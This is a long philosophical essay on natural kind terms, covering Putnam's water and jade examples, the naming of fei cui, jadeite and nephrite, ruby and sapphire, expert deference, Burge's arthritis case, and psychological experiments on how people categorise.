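Hoefer and Martí also present belief in such essences as part of scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe a world that exists independently of us. Häggqvist points out that Needham and Hendry agree about which particles exist and how they behave, but disagree about where to draw the boundaries of a substance. One can be a realist about the particles while rejecting essences.

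### Conditions and the number of substances

Most of these arguments concern which properties make something water, not whether water is a natural kind. Needham, whom Tahko quotes, has asked whether the term "natural kind" is any improvement on "substance". Seifert, in *Why Water May Not Be a Natural Kind After All* (2025), keeps the term but argues that water may fail the usual criteria for it. A sample counts as a substance only if it is chemically stable, and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry defines stability relative to a stated or assumed standard. Chemists choose that standard, and in 1982 they changed the standard pressure from 101,325 to 100,000 pascals. Seifert concludes that stability is partly artificial, whereas the members of a natural kind are supposed to share natural properties.

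One reply is that chemists choose the conditions but not whether water is stable under them. Seifert sees two problems with this reply. Anything that is stable under some conditions, however extreme, would count as a substance. And since ions are stable under some conditions, there would be many intermediate substances between the familiar ones, while natural kinds are supposed to have sharp boundaries. Seifert admits that the second problem is modest, because a realist can give up the demand for sharp boundaries. The 1982 change made no difference to any glass of water, which suggests that the only artificial part of stability is the choice of what to report.

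Conditions can nevertheless affect how many substances there are. Hendry describes biphenyls, molecules in which two rings of carbon atoms turn about the bond that joins them. If bulky groups of atoms are attached to the rings, they hinder this turning. When the material is warm, the rings can still turn past each other, and chemists count one substance. Below a certain temperature, each molecule is stuck in one of two mirror-image forms, which chemists can separate. Cooling has then turned one substance into two, without any discovery or change of definition.

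If people had a single name for the warm material, they could reasonably keep using it for both cold forms. The premise that samples of one substance share a structure would not determine whether they should. The two forms share a structure if only how the atoms are connected counts, but not if which way the rings are turned counts too.

### The chemist's word and everyone else's

The reference premise assumes that "water" names a single substance in the chemist's sense. In *Water Is Not H2O* (2006), Michael Weisberg attacked the more general assumption that everyday kinds and scientific kinds match one to one, which he called the coordination principle. Chemists group molecules differently for different purposes, sometimes separating isotopes and sometimes ignoring them, so no single chemical kind matches the everyday word. Weisberg was sympathetic to externalism but thought its defenders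 needed a better account of how everyday words connect to scientific ones.

Seawater accounts for nearly all the water on Earth's surface, but it is a mixture, about 3.5 per cent salt by weight, and not a single substance. Someone who points at the sea and defines water as "the same substance as this" has to ignore the salt, and pointing alone gives them no reason to do so.

Hendry, who defends the substance premise, agrees with much of this. He thinks that people use many ordinary substance names in too many incompatible ways for the names to have an extension, and that chemists had to clarify their concepts before they could discover what water is. His defence therefore supports a claim about the substance chemists call water, but leaves it doubtful whether a sailor in 1750 was talking about exactly that substance. Because jade is a gemstone of variable composition and chemists do not use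 the word, he classes it with milk and wool, and denies that its lack of a single microstructure counts against essentialism about chemical substances. This protects the substance premise, but the premise then has no bearing on what "jade" applies to.

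## Jade: one name, two minerals, then more

Putnam wrote only a few lines about jade in 1975. He said that the word applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, although "the Chinese do not recognize a difference". Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, but both have the same unusual texture. He then compared jade to water on an Earth where H2O and XYZ are both plentiful, and where there would therefore be two kinds of water.

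His remark about China is wrong. Chinese carvers worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite reached them in quantity, and they gave the new stone its own name. LaPorte therefore compares them with the visitors to Twin Earth, who find a liquid that looks like water long after they began using the word "water". That comparison also needs correcting, because the Chinese word was never reserved for nephrite.

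### Yù and the kingfisher stone

Much of the history of these names is in *Broken Bangle* (2025), by Liu, Hughes and colleagues. The book also campaigns to replace the gem name "jadeite", and its authors work in the gem trade. Liu chairs the Gemmological Association of Hong Kong, Hughes co-founded a gem laboratory, and a dealer in Burmese jade helped sponsor the book. ChatGPT produced most of the translations, which are a reasonable guide to what Chinese writers reported but weaker evidence where an argument depends on a single word.

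The Chinese word usually translated as "jade" is yù. The most admired yù is the near-white nephrite from the rivers around Hetian (Khotan), in the far west of China, but the word also covers agate, turquoise, lapis lazuli and many other stones that are beautiful, take a polish and are tough enough to carve finely. One of the four traditional "great jades" was turquoise. Another came from Xiuyan, and a single carving of it may be nephrite, serpentine or both. Liu and colleagues compare yù to "pearl", which English speakers use for freshwater, saltwater and even non-nacreous pearls.

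The Burmese stone became known as fei cui, the Chinese name for the kingfisher. Writers had used this name for a green ornamental stone, probably a different one, as early as the eleventh century. The historian Sun Laichen found that people in Yunnan, the Chinese province next to Burma, were using it for the Burmese stone by 1719. Large-scale trade began after hostilities between China and Burma ended in 1784.

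The scholar Ji Yun, writing between 1789 and 1798, remembered when people did not treat fei cui as jade. They considered it a mere stone, like the dull yellow one from Lantian, and added "jade" to its name only as a suffix. By the time he wrote, it had become a precious jade and cost far more than "real jade".

If the translation is right, the word yù had a wide use and a narrow one. Carved fei cui counted as yù in the wide sense, but in the narrow sense it was not "real jade", even when it cost more than real jade did. Fei cui's status rose because the Qing court and nobility liked its vivid colours. Ji Yun doesn't mention any discovery about what it was made of.

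### The stone of the flank

The European names come from a medical belief. In the sixteenth century, Spaniards in Mexico and Central America found people wearing green stones that Nahuatl speakers called chalchihuitl. The Spaniards believed the stones cured kidney disease and called them *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the flank". French writers borrowed *ijada* as "l'ejade", and others later miswrote this as "le jade". Mineralogists took the word "nephrite" from the Latin translation, *lapis nephriticus*.

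According to Liu and colleagues, the American stones were what gemmologists now call jadeite. "Jade" and "nephrite" therefore both come from names for jadeite, although "nephrite" now refers to the other mineral.

This is a problem for a simple version of Kripke's baptism. If a name always applied only to the kind of stuff in the first sample, "nephrite" would still apply to the American stone, and white stones from Hetian would never have been jade. Nobody accepts either conclusion. A causal theorist can reply, as Devitt does, that later samples count too, and by the nineteenth century Europeans had long applied both words to stones from Asia. But then a mistake can change what a word applies to if enough people keep making it.

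The French chemist Alexis Damour separated the two stones. In 1845 and 1846 he published an analysis of a milky white jade that had been cut in India and probably came from China. He found that its composition was closest to that of tremolite, a known mineral, and suggested that collectors label it "compact tremolite". Liu and colleagues say that he also named the stone "nephrite" by mistake. The passage they quote doesn't support this, since he reports in it that mineralogists already spoke of "nephritic jade or oriental jade".

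Bright green carvings reached Paris after French troops helped sack the Summer Palace outside Beijing in 1860. Damour asked whether this green jade differed from white jade in anything more important than colour. He found that its composition was different, and in 1863 he named the green mineral *jadéite*. Two years later he reported having learned from a Chinese merchant in Paris that local people called it "fy-tse".

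So Putnam's case did happen, but in France. French speakers had unknowingly used one word for two minerals, and Damour, the chemist who told them apart, went on calling both jade. He needed a new name for the new species to classify minerals, but he had no reason to drop the old name for either stone.

### Two formulas and a shared texture

Nephrite consists mainly of tremolite or of actinolite, in which iron replaces some of the magnesium:

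tremolite: Ca₂Mg₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂

actinolite: Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂

jadeite: NaAlSi₂O₆

Putnam's summary left out silicon and oxygen, although they make up 8 of the 10 atoms in the formula for jadeite and 32 of the 41 in the formula for tremolite. They form long chains, which are single in jadeite, a pyroxene, and double in tremolite and actinolite, which are amphiboles.

The two stones differ somewhat more than he suggested, and an experienced carver could tell them apart without chemical tests. Jadeite is slightly harder and more than a tenth denser than nephrite. Buyers in China pay most for nephrite when it is nearly white and for fei cui when it is emerald green.

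Jadeite and nephrite share properties that are useful to carvers. Both are masses of tiny interlocking crystals that take a fine polish and are usually translucent when finished. Both are also very tough, meaning they resist breaking. The fibres in nephrite are matted together, and carvers can cut it into vases with walls as thin as eggshell.

A large single crystal of tremolite has the right formula for nephrite, but it splits easily and nobody would call it jade. Composition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being jade in the modern Western sense. Jade is tough because of how its crystals fit together, which is also microstructure, though on a larger scale than the arrangement of atoms. At that scale, nephrite and fei cui share a feature that explains why both are good for carving. The resemblance is loose, since nephrite's crystals are fibres while fei cui's are often grains.

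### What was in the "jadeite"

Damour had also thought green jade was a single mineral. A mineral has a definite crystal structure and a composition that varies only within limits, whereas a rock can contain several minerals. The French mineralogist Alfred Lacroix pointed out in 1930 that green jade is a rock, which he called jadeitite, but gemmologists kept calling it jadeite.

In 1984 the Hong Kong gemmologist Ouyang Chiu Mei reported that some fei cui contains another pyroxene, kosmochlor. Other researchers added a third, omphacite, in 1998:

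kosmochlor: NaCrSi₂O₆

omphacite: (Ca,Na)(Mg,Fe,Al)Si₂O₆

These minerals grade into one another. If chromium replaces a fraction x of the aluminium in jadeite, the formula becomes

NaAl₁₋ₓCrₓSi₂O₆,

which is jadeite when x = 0 and kosmochlor when x = 1. A little chromium turns the stone green, and more makes the green deeper. Somewhere along the way mineralogists have to decide where one species ends and the next begins, and they usually choose the halfway point. No such series connects jadeite with tremolite, so Damour could separate green jade from white without choosing a cut-off.

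Liu and colleagues describe a court bead, believed to date from the Qing dynasty, that earlier analyses had suggested was jadeite. Newer instruments showed that it was mostly omphacite, with a smaller amount of jadeite.

They also tested a vivid green stone about a centimetre long. Infrared tests indicated jadeite on the top and omphacite on the underside, and gave a mixed result on the side. Under an electron microscope, the surface was mainly omphacite, with small veins and patches of jadeite. The mineral name a laboratory gave this stone could therefore depend on which part it tested.

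### Three labels or one

In 2014 Franz and colleagues proposed naming each stone after its most abundant mineral, as "jadeite jade", "omphacite jade" or "kosmochlor jade". A laboratory would identify that mineral by testing 20 points on the surface of a medium-grained stone, and more if the grain was finer or the stone uneven. Liu and colleagues object that a necklace of 100 beads would need at least 2,000 tests, which would still reveal nothing about the inside of the beads.

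Twenty points are also too few for some stones. Suppose that omphacite covers 60 per cent of the surface and jadeite the rest, and treat each point as an independent random draw. If X is the number of points that test as omphacite, then

P(X ≤ 9) ≈ 0.13 and P(X = 10) ≈ 0.12.

The stone gets the wrong label about one time in eight, and the count is tied almost as often. If omphacite covers 80 per cent, the chance of a wrong label falls below one in a thousand. The method works well when one mineral clearly dominates, but two careful laboratories could give an evenly mixed stone different names.

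The alternative is to use one name, fei cui, for jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor. An earlier Hong Kong definition required jadeite to be the main mineral, but allowed smaller amounts of the other two. *A Western look on Fei Cui and Jadeite nomenclature* (2013), from the Swiss gem laboratory SSEF, gives this definition. The Gemmological Association of Hong Kong dropped the requirement in its *Standard Methods for Testing Fei Cui for Hong Kong* (2016), so any of the three can now be the main mineral.

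| Main mineral in the stone | Earlier Hong Kong definition | Hong Kong since 2016 | Label by main mineral |
|---|---|---|---|
| jadeite | fei cui | fei cui | jadeite jade |
| omphacite | not fei cui | fei cui | omphacite jade |
| kosmochlor | not fei cui | fei cui | kosmochlor jade |
| tremolite | not fei cui | not fei cui | nephrite |

Taken literally, the earlier definition excluded the court bead. Hong Kong's gemmologists changed the definition and kept such stones as fei cui.

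The criteria of the Hong Kong government's laboratory accreditation scheme (HOKLAS, 2023) now require accredited laboratories to follow the 2016 definition strictly when they classify a stone as natural or treated. The government's qualifications framework (HKQF) also cites the definition as a reference for jade testers, together with the mainland's national standard for gem testing, GB/T 16553-2017.

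Mainland rules do not require a full mineral breakdown either, according to Liu and colleagues. They add that the mainland standard requires fei cui to have "arts & crafts value", to stop dealers from selling rock below gem quality under that name. Two pieces can therefore have the same composition, yet only one counts as fei cui because the other is not good enough to carve.

Most gemmologists elsewhere have preferred to name the three minerals separately, as did CIBJO, the World Jewellery Confederation, in its rules for coloured stones (CIBJO, *Harmonisation of standards, terminology and testing methods critical for Chinese trade's development*). A CIBJO working group has since drafted a definition of fei cui that allows any combination of the three. CIBJO's draft guide (2026) sets out a taxonomy for the terms fei cui, jade, jadeite, jadeitite, nephrite and yù.

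Liu and colleagues' best argument is that people don't normally name a rock after one of its minerals. Nobody calls lapis lazuli "lazurite" or marble "calcite", and doing so would make it hard to tell whether someone meant the rock or the mineral. This is a good reason to stop calling the gem jadeite, but it supports "jadeitite" as much as "fei cui".

The paper chooses between those two on practical grounds. A geologist's name depends on which pyroxene dominates, and nobody can be sure of that without cutting the stone. The mineral also makes no difference to quality, since some excellent stones are mostly jadeite and others mostly omphacite. Chinese buyers, who form by far the largest market, already know the name fei cui. In the paper's view, gemmology exists to help people trade. Collectors who want to know exactly what a stone contains can pay for a fuller analysis.

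Liu and colleagues' proposal to use a single name removes the boundaries among the three pyroxenes, and with them most of the disputes about fine stones, but it still requires a boundary between fei cui and other rocks. They suggest that the three pyroxenes should make up about half the stone or more, though they admit that this figure is arbitrary and difficult to check.

When researchers found that the court bead was mostly omphacite, they concluded that it had never been mostly jadeite and that the earlier label "jadeite" was wrong. This is how Putnam expected a natural kind term to work. The term "fei cui", however, still applied to the bead after the discovery.

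### Whether the Chinese made a decision

LaPorte treats jade much as he treats heavy water, as a case that past use left open until people decided it. The argument appears in *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence* (2003), the chapter of his book that turns from biology to chemistry. He argues that a good theory of reference should recognise indeterminacy where it exists, but he doesn't reject the causal theory.

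His argument about jade runs roughly as follows:

1. For thousands of years, the Chinese word for jade referred only to nephrite.
2. When jadeite arrived, carvers saw at once that it was a different mineral.
3. After a period of uncertainty, people extended the word to jadeite.
4. They made no mistake in doing so, and would have made none if they had refused.
5. So past use had left the matter open, and sameness of microstructure is not necessary for sharing a name.

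If this is right, Putnam's verdict that XYZ is not water is one permissible choice, and people could equally well have decided that it is water.

The breadth of yù casts doubt on the first step. People who apply a word to both turquoise and nephrite are not using it for a single inner nature. If they then apply it to fei cui as well, that is little evidence about "water", which Putnam thought speakers intended to use for one kind of liquid. LaPorte could restrict his argument to the narrow use, Ji Yun's "real jade", but nothing in Ji Yun's remark suggests that people had extended this use to fei cui.

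In his 2004 review of the book, Neil Levy raised a related doubt, asking how much the distinction between the two stones matters to the Chinese. If they regularly distinguish the stones, he suggested, their calling both jade may be no more significant than English speakers' calling koalas "bears". Liu and colleagues' evidence supports him. Fei cui has had its own name for three centuries, and Chinese speakers find it redundant to add yù to it.

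Hong Kong's change of definition looks like a better example for LaPorte, because it was a deliberate choice by people who knew how the minerals differed. It shows that people can extend a word to minerals with a different microstructure when they have reason to. But they might have been giving the word a new meaning, which would look the same to an observer. To show that the old meaning left open whether the word applied to the other minerals, LaPorte needs evidence that competent speakers would previously have accepted either answer.

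Hacking (2007), in *The contingencies of ambiguity*, treats the double use of "jade" as a product of historical chance. If Damour had met the Chinese merchant before 1863, for example, he might have based his new name on "fy-tse". Green jade might then have lost its connection with the word "jade", and Putnam would have had no example. It would be risky to base a theory of how kind words must work on an outcome that could so easily have been different.

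Jade is also a bigger problem for Kripke than for Putnam, if Hacking is right that Putnam's kinds depend on people's interests. A carver cares about toughness and polish, and by those standards the two stones can count as the same material. Someone who thinks a kind has an essence regardless of people's interests has to say that jade is two kinds with one name.

Another response distinguishes scientific natural kinds from common ones, which people rely on in everyday life. Until the 1860s, "jade" seemed to be an ordinary natural kind term, but it now covers two chemically different materials. On this view, "jade" is still a natural kind term, but it names a common kind. Someone who learns that a stone is jade can predict that it will take a polish and survive delicate carving, and its interlocking crystals explain why.

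One argument for this view imagines a newly found stone with all of jade's surface properties. If "jade" were short for a list of those properties, the stone would automatically count as jade. But people might hesitate to call it jade until they knew more about it, which suggests that they take jade to have a nature of its own. The view risks admitting too many common kinds, since cooks can also make useful predictions about vegetables. A defender can reply that vegetables have no shared structure comparable to jade's texture, but must still explain how much shared structure a kind needs.

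Critics of LaPorte can also deny that jade is relevant to chemical kinds. Chemists do not classify substances as jade or ruby, and a familiar name can survive without reflecting anything about chemistry. Many chemists still say "acetylene", although the systematic name is "ethyne". Hendry similarly groups jade with milk and wool. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from jade to the elements, but if it is right, Putnam can't use jade as his model for the mixed Earth either.

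### Ruby and sapphire

The reverse happened with ruby and sapphire. Jewellers had long treated them as two gems, but around the beginning of the nineteenth century mineralogists established that both are corundum, or aluminium oxide (Al₂O₃). The colours come from small impurities. In ruby, chromium usually replaces about 1 per cent or less of the aluminium, while blue sapphire contains traces of iron and titanium.

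Mineralogists now use the single name "corundum" for rubies and sapphires, and the International Mineralogical Association does not accept colour varieties as separate minerals. Jewellers kept both old names but widened "sapphire", which once meant blue corundum and now covers every colour except red. They therefore treated shared microstructure as a good enough reason to call yellow and green stones sapphires, but not to call rubies sapphires.

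LaPorte contrasts ruby with topaz. People first used "topaz" only for yellow stones, but when they found blue ones with essentially the same microstructure, they extended the word to them. They could have extended "ruby" to stones of other colors in the same way, but did not. He concludes that sharing a microstructure is not sufficient for sharing a name, and he thinks jade shows that it is not necessary either.

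An essentialist might answer that ruby does have its own microstructure, that of corundum with enough chromium in it. But although chromium causes the red colour, jewellers judge by eye whether a stone is red enough to be a ruby. With less chromium, the same mineral is a pink sapphire, and no natural gap separates the two. Chromium also replaces aluminium in the pyroxenes, where mineralogists change the name from jadeite to kosmochlor once about half the aluminium has been replaced.

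The two sets of names suit different purposes. A customer who orders a ruby is paying for a red stone, and a jeweller could not justify delivering a blue one because it has the same formula. Corundum is also used as an abrasive because it is very hard, and someone who buys it to grind metal has no reason to care about its colour.

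## Elms and gold rings: leaving the boundary to experts

Most people who buy a ruby cannot test it, so they rely on the jeweller to tell them what it is. Putnam thought people similarly rely on experts to determine what their words apply to. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

### The division of linguistic labour

Most people who wear a gold wedding ring care whether it is really gold, but they can't find out by looking. Putnam compared the community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others of selling them, and others of telling whether something is gold. Everyone who cares about gold has to learn the word "gold", but only those who test it need a reliable way to recognise the metal. This arrangement depends on the ordinary division of labour, because if only the people who could test gold had reason to talk about it, nobody else would learn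 the word.

Putnam's second example was his own ignorance of trees. He said his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. To rule out a difference in his mind as the explanation, he imagined a Twin Earth where the two names are swapped. His double there is in the same psychological state but means beeches when he says "elm". His example of aluminium and molybdenum pans makes the same point.

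Putnam concluded that when a word depends on experts, the average speaker learns nothing that fixes its extension, which is fixed only by the state of the whole community. Some words are like hammers, which one person can use, and others are like steamships, which need a crew. He thought "chair" needs no experts, but he proposed that every language community has at least some words whose criteria only some speakers know, and that everyone else's use of these words depends on cooperation with those speakers. He left it to sociolinguists to find out whether very simple societies are exceptions. The hypothesis is modest, since a single plant name that only healers can apply would be nearly enough to confirm it for a given community.

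"Water" in 1750 is a different case, because the two Oscars had no experts to defer to. Putnam mentioned that one could treat it as a division of labour across time, with people in 1750 relying on later chemists, but he did not develop the idea. LaPorte's heavy-water planet suggests that deferring to later chemists need not yield a single answer, since his two groups of chemists reach opposite verdicts.

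### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's examples concern what words apply to. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point to what people think, with an argument in three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, for example that it stiffens the joints. He tells his doctor he is afraid that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
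2. Now suppose that the man's body, his experiences and the words he hears are all the same up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, but that doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh.
3. In the second situation, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. He therefore has no beliefs about arthritis, and what he fears is something else.

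So the man's thoughts differ between the two situations, although the only relevant difference is in how other people use a word. The case also goes beyond natural kinds, because the rule that arthritis affects only joints comes from a definition, while gold and pyrite differ in structure whatever anyone calls them. As Briscoe notes, Burge's later arguments cover everyday words such as "bread", "knife" and "mud".

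One could object that the man had his own concept, which covered ailments of the thigh as well as the joints, so that what he told the doctor was true. But then he had no reason to withdraw it, and could have replied that he was using the word differently. His readiness to accept correction suggests that he meant to talk about whatever doctors call arthritis. This evidence isn't conclusive, since he may only have decided to speak as doctors do from then on. He may also have been mistaken about medicine rather than about the word, like someone who wrongly believes that a certain infection can reach the lungs. If so, the case is weaker evidence that a person can misunderstand a word and still have the thoughts it expresses.

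### Recognising a kind and fixing it

Briscoe thinks that experts help people recognise what a word applies to but do not determine what it applies to. He argues that Putnam used "fix" in two senses. In one sense, a person fixes the extension of "gold" if she can tell which things are gold. A chemist can do this, and most people can't. In the other sense, something fixes the extension if it determines which things count as gold. For this, Briscoe thinks, an ordinary speaker needs only some samples of gold and the intention to use the word for whatever shares their underlying structure. When she takes a ring to an expert, she learns whether the ring is gold, not what "gold" means.

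Putnam's own writings give this view some support. He held that the extension of "gold" had stayed the same for two thousand years, which is hard to explain if experts determine that extension, because their tests have changed so much. Briscoe points out that in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) Putnam also denied that expert knowledge accounts for the difference between what "water" refers to on Earth and on Twin Earth.

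Elms are harder for Briscoe to explain. Putnam had presumably walked past many elms and beeches, but he couldn't tell them apart, so he had no samples of elm to tie the word to. Briscoe gives two replies. The first, from Michael Dummett, is that elms and beeches differ visibly in their leaves and bark, so someone who can't tell them apart only partly understands the English words. The second, from John Searle, is that such a person may have his own concept, "tree of the species that the experts I rely on call 'elm'", in which case his own understanding determines what his word applies to.

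However, Searle's description mentions the experts. If they had used "elm" for beeches, Putnam's word would have applied to beeches too. Briscoe can still say that the speaker intends this, but he can't say that in this case experts only help with recognition.

Botanists can be wrong about which trees are elms. If they mistook a grove of elms for a related species, most people would say that the trees had been elms all along, and so would the botanists once they noticed the error. The survey paper *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* distinguishes three things to which a speaker might defer: the community's current usage, the current experts, and the nature of the thing itself. Putnam needed other people to connect his word "elm" to the right trees, but discoveries about the nature of those trees could then prove the same people wrong. By contrast, if doctors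 all agreed to use "arthritis" for inflamed muscles as well, a closer look at muscles would not prove them wrong.

### What experts can settle after a split

These two forms of deference have different results when a kind splits. If a speaker defers to the nature of the samples, and they turn out to have two natures, experts can tell her about both, but this doesn't settle whether her word covers one or both. If she defers to the experts' usage, their decision settles the matter for her, even though they had no further fact to guide them. Chemists who knew radium G's place in the periodic table, for example, still had to decide whether to call it lead.

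An assayer can discover how much gold a ring contains, but chemistry doesn't determine how much it must contain to be a gold ring, so people have to decide. In Britain, a jeweller may sell a ring that is 37.5 per cent gold as 9-carat gold, because the law sets the minimum at that figure.

Deferring to experts gives a buyer an answer only if there is one recognised group of experts and they agree. According to *Explaining Expert Categorisation*, thinkers like Putnam imply that experts can say conclusively and unanimously what kind of thing something is. But Soddy and Russell disagreed about radium G, and jewellers and mineralogists sort rubies and sapphires differently without either group being wrong.

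Dupré argued in 1981 that this is common with plants and animals. When he wrote, botanists placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but gardeners did not call them lilies. Cooks have good reason to distinguish onions from garlic, while botanists put both in the genus *Allium*, along with leeks and several hundred other species. Zoologists have no group that contains all the moths and no butterflies, because butterflies are one of the many branches of moths. Dupré concluded that ordinary speakers classify living things for their own purposes and have no general obligation to defer to biologists.

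Botanists have since moved onions and garlic from the lily family to the amaryllis family. A gardener who had deferred to them about "lily" would have had to start calling onions lilies and later stop, although the plants had not changed.

A defender of Putnam can reply that each word has its own experts. Cooks are the authorities on "garlic", gardeners on "lily" and botanists on *Allium*. This is plausible, but someone must then know which experts to defer to, and the group that knows most about a plant's structure may not be the right one. Sometimes two groups have a claim to the same word. Carpenters make cedar chests from western red cedar, which belongs to the cypress family, while botanists' true cedars belong to the pine family. A customer who orders a cedar chest without thinking about this has not deferred to either group in particular.

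### How far people defer

Psychologists have tested whether people defer to experts. In a 1990 experiment by Barbara Malt, participants read about objects halfway between two categories, such as a tree halfway between an oak and a maple. For natural kinds, 75 per cent chose "ask an expert", while for artefacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63 per cent chose "call it whichever you want". The result for natural kinds doesn't prove that people defer, because a person can ask for an expert's opinion and then ignore it.

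Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, therefore told people what the experts had said. Ninety psychology students imagined buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and discovering that it was genetically modified. It looked, smelled and tasted normal. Each student judged every food twice, once after reading that most biologists said it was an apple (or potato, and so on) and once after reading that most said it was not. Another 62 students read the same stories with "shoppers" in place of "biologists". The table shows how often, as a percentage, students answered that the food was still what it looked like.

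| Change to the food | Biologists say yes | Biologists say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genetically modified, with no details | 88 | 24 | 86 | 64 |
| half its genes from other fruit, vegetables, fish or birds | 86 | 23 | 71 | 45 |
| half its genes from outside that group | 63 | 27 | 44 | 31 |

In the first row, the biologists' verdict changed the result by about 63 percentage points and the shoppers' verdict by about 23. Since shoppers have no special knowledge of genes, some of the apparent deference to biologists may be ordinary conformity. Participants also resisted verdicts they found implausible. One wrote that it was fine for biologists to call the thing a fruit, but not for them to deny that it was one.

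The results were similar for chemical kinds. In *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (2003), Braisby used water, salt, soap and vitamin C that a new process had altered so much that the makers had to give them a new chemical formula. On average, 60 participants said yes to 3.0 of the four substances when chemists said yes and to 0.4 when chemists said no, a change of 65 per cent of the possible answers. Another 60 participants heard what shoppers thought, and their averages were 1.9 and 1.1, a change of 20 per cent. Half of the first group always followed the chemists, while 9 of the 60 people in the second group always followed the shoppers.

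Braisby takes the limited deference as evidence against the view that people classify by hidden essences alone. It is weaker evidence against Putnam, who said that speakers depend on experts but not that they accept every verdict. The experiments also don't test how people respond to widespread disagreement, the situation that matters most after a split, because each story gave the opinion of only one group, and most of its members agreed.

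People also differ in how much they defer. Braisby and Hanlon (2010), in *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, gave the simplest of the food stories to 40 people, half students and half working people from the neighbourhood. Of these, 53 per cent always followed the biologists, 35 per cent never did, and 13 per cent did so for only some foods. Participants also took a test that involved finding a simple shape hidden in a complex figure. Of those who did worse, 89 per cent always deferred, compared with 23 per cent of those who did better. With so few participants these percentages are rough, but the difference is large. It suggests that two speakers of the same language can differ in whether they leave a word's boundary to experts at all.

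The same participants said whether they would eat the food if a friend served it at a dinner party. Braisby and Hanlon report how often, on average, the answers agreed with the biologists. Those averages imply that the biologists' verdicts changed how often people called the food an apple, potato, salmon or chicken by about 62 percentage points, but how often they were willing to eat it by only about 10. Most were still willing to eat it when biologists said it wasn't what it looked like.

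## What ordinary speakers say when appearance and structure come apart

Participants in Braisby's experiments heard someone else's verdict before giving their own. Other researchers have told people only how a thing looks and what it consists of, then asked what to call it. If microstructure determines what "water" applies to, and speakers use the word accordingly, they should call a liquid water when they believe it is H2O and refuse when they believe it isn't.

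### How much H2O makes a liquid water

In *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), Malt tested with 159 undergraduates whether people call a liquid water because of how much H2O they believe it contains. Some of the students estimated the percentage of H2O in various liquids, only some of which people call water. Even on a weak version of the hypothesis, every liquid called water should get a higher estimate than every other liquid, but this was not the case. For example, the students estimated that tea was 91 per cent H2O and salt water 83 per cent, a comparison that Tobia, Newman and Knobe highlight in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020).

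The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea is water, and that people call it "tea" only because the more specific name is more useful. But Malt had also asked her students which sentences sounded acceptable. They accepted that drinks like tea are "only partly water", but did not accept that description for the liquids they called water, even though salt water is just as much a mixture.

In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with Italian speakers and added a group of chemists. This table gives the average estimated percentage of H2O, with the range across liquids in brackets. Each cell is based on estimates from 22 or 23 people.

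| | Liquids called water | Other watery liquids |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69 (46–82) | 51 (26–82) |
| Chemists | 96 (85–100) | 68 (6–96) |

The ranges overlap even for chemists. Different people rated the two lists, so some of the overlap may come from differences in how they used the scale. Laypeople also greatly underestimated the H2O content of the liquids in the right-hand column, which average about 76 per cent. But the hypothesis is about what people believe, so it fails even though their estimates were wrong.

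How people use a liquid mattered more than its estimated H2O content. Laypeople tended to rate a liquid as a more typical example of water when other laypeople considered it more central to human life (a correlation of 0.87), while estimates of H2O did not predict typicality. For chemists, centrality accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in typicality, and including estimates of H2O raised this to only 67 per cent. The chemists differed more clearly from laypeople in their responses to the sentences. They were as ready as laypeople to accept that something was a type of water, but readier to add that it was only partly water.

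These results refute the idea that people decide what to call water by estimating how much H2O it contains. They are weaker evidence against Putnam, because he was asking about a liquid that contains no H2O, while tea and salt water are mixtures that contain a lot of it.

### Raccoons, skunks and hollow dogs

Experiments with children have separated appearance from inner nature more sharply. In studies published in 1989, Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had shaved, dyed black with a white stripe, and fitted with a sac of smelly liquid. Most kindergarten children said it was now a skunk, but by about age nine, nearly all said it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages agreed that a coffeepot made into a bird feeder had become a bird feeder. When Keil described animals that looked like horses but had the insides of cows and cows for parents, older children tended to call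 them cows.

Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found signs of the same thinking in children aged four and five. In a 1991 study, they asked children to imagine a dog without its blood and bones, or without its fur. The children were more likely to say it would no longer be a dog without its insides than without its fur. In another of their stories, retold by Mazzuca and colleagues, goats adopt a kangaroo, and preschool children expected the kangaroo to be good at hopping but not at climbing.

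Keil's youngest children may have done worse because the doctors in his story made the raccoon look just like another familiar animal. A dog without fur doesn't look like anything else in particular, so a child has no obvious alternative name for it.

Psychologists call this way of thinking psychological essentialism. According to *childhood essentialism* (2025), the essence is a "placeholder". People believe that the members of a category share something that makes them what they are, even if they don't know what it is. Putnam attributed a similar belief to the English speakers of 1750.

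However, Keil's raccoon still has raccoon parents as well as raccoon insides, so a child who still calls it a raccoon may be going by its parentage rather than its insides. The same problem arises with the cow that looks like a horse. A placeholder also doesn't settle how to classify an animal with the insides of one species and the parents of another, just as pointing at a glass of water doesn't settle whether its isotopes matter.

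### Twin Earth as a questionnaire

Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton tested adults in 1996 with stories like Putnam's, including one in which a cat called Tibby turns out to be a robot controlled from Mars. Devitt and Porter (2021), who review this research in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, report that 58 per cent of the answers in one experiment and 76 per cent in another fitted Kripke and Putnam's theory. Many people also contradicted themselves, agreeing, for example, both that Tibby was a cat though not a mammal, and that Tibby was not a cat but a robot.

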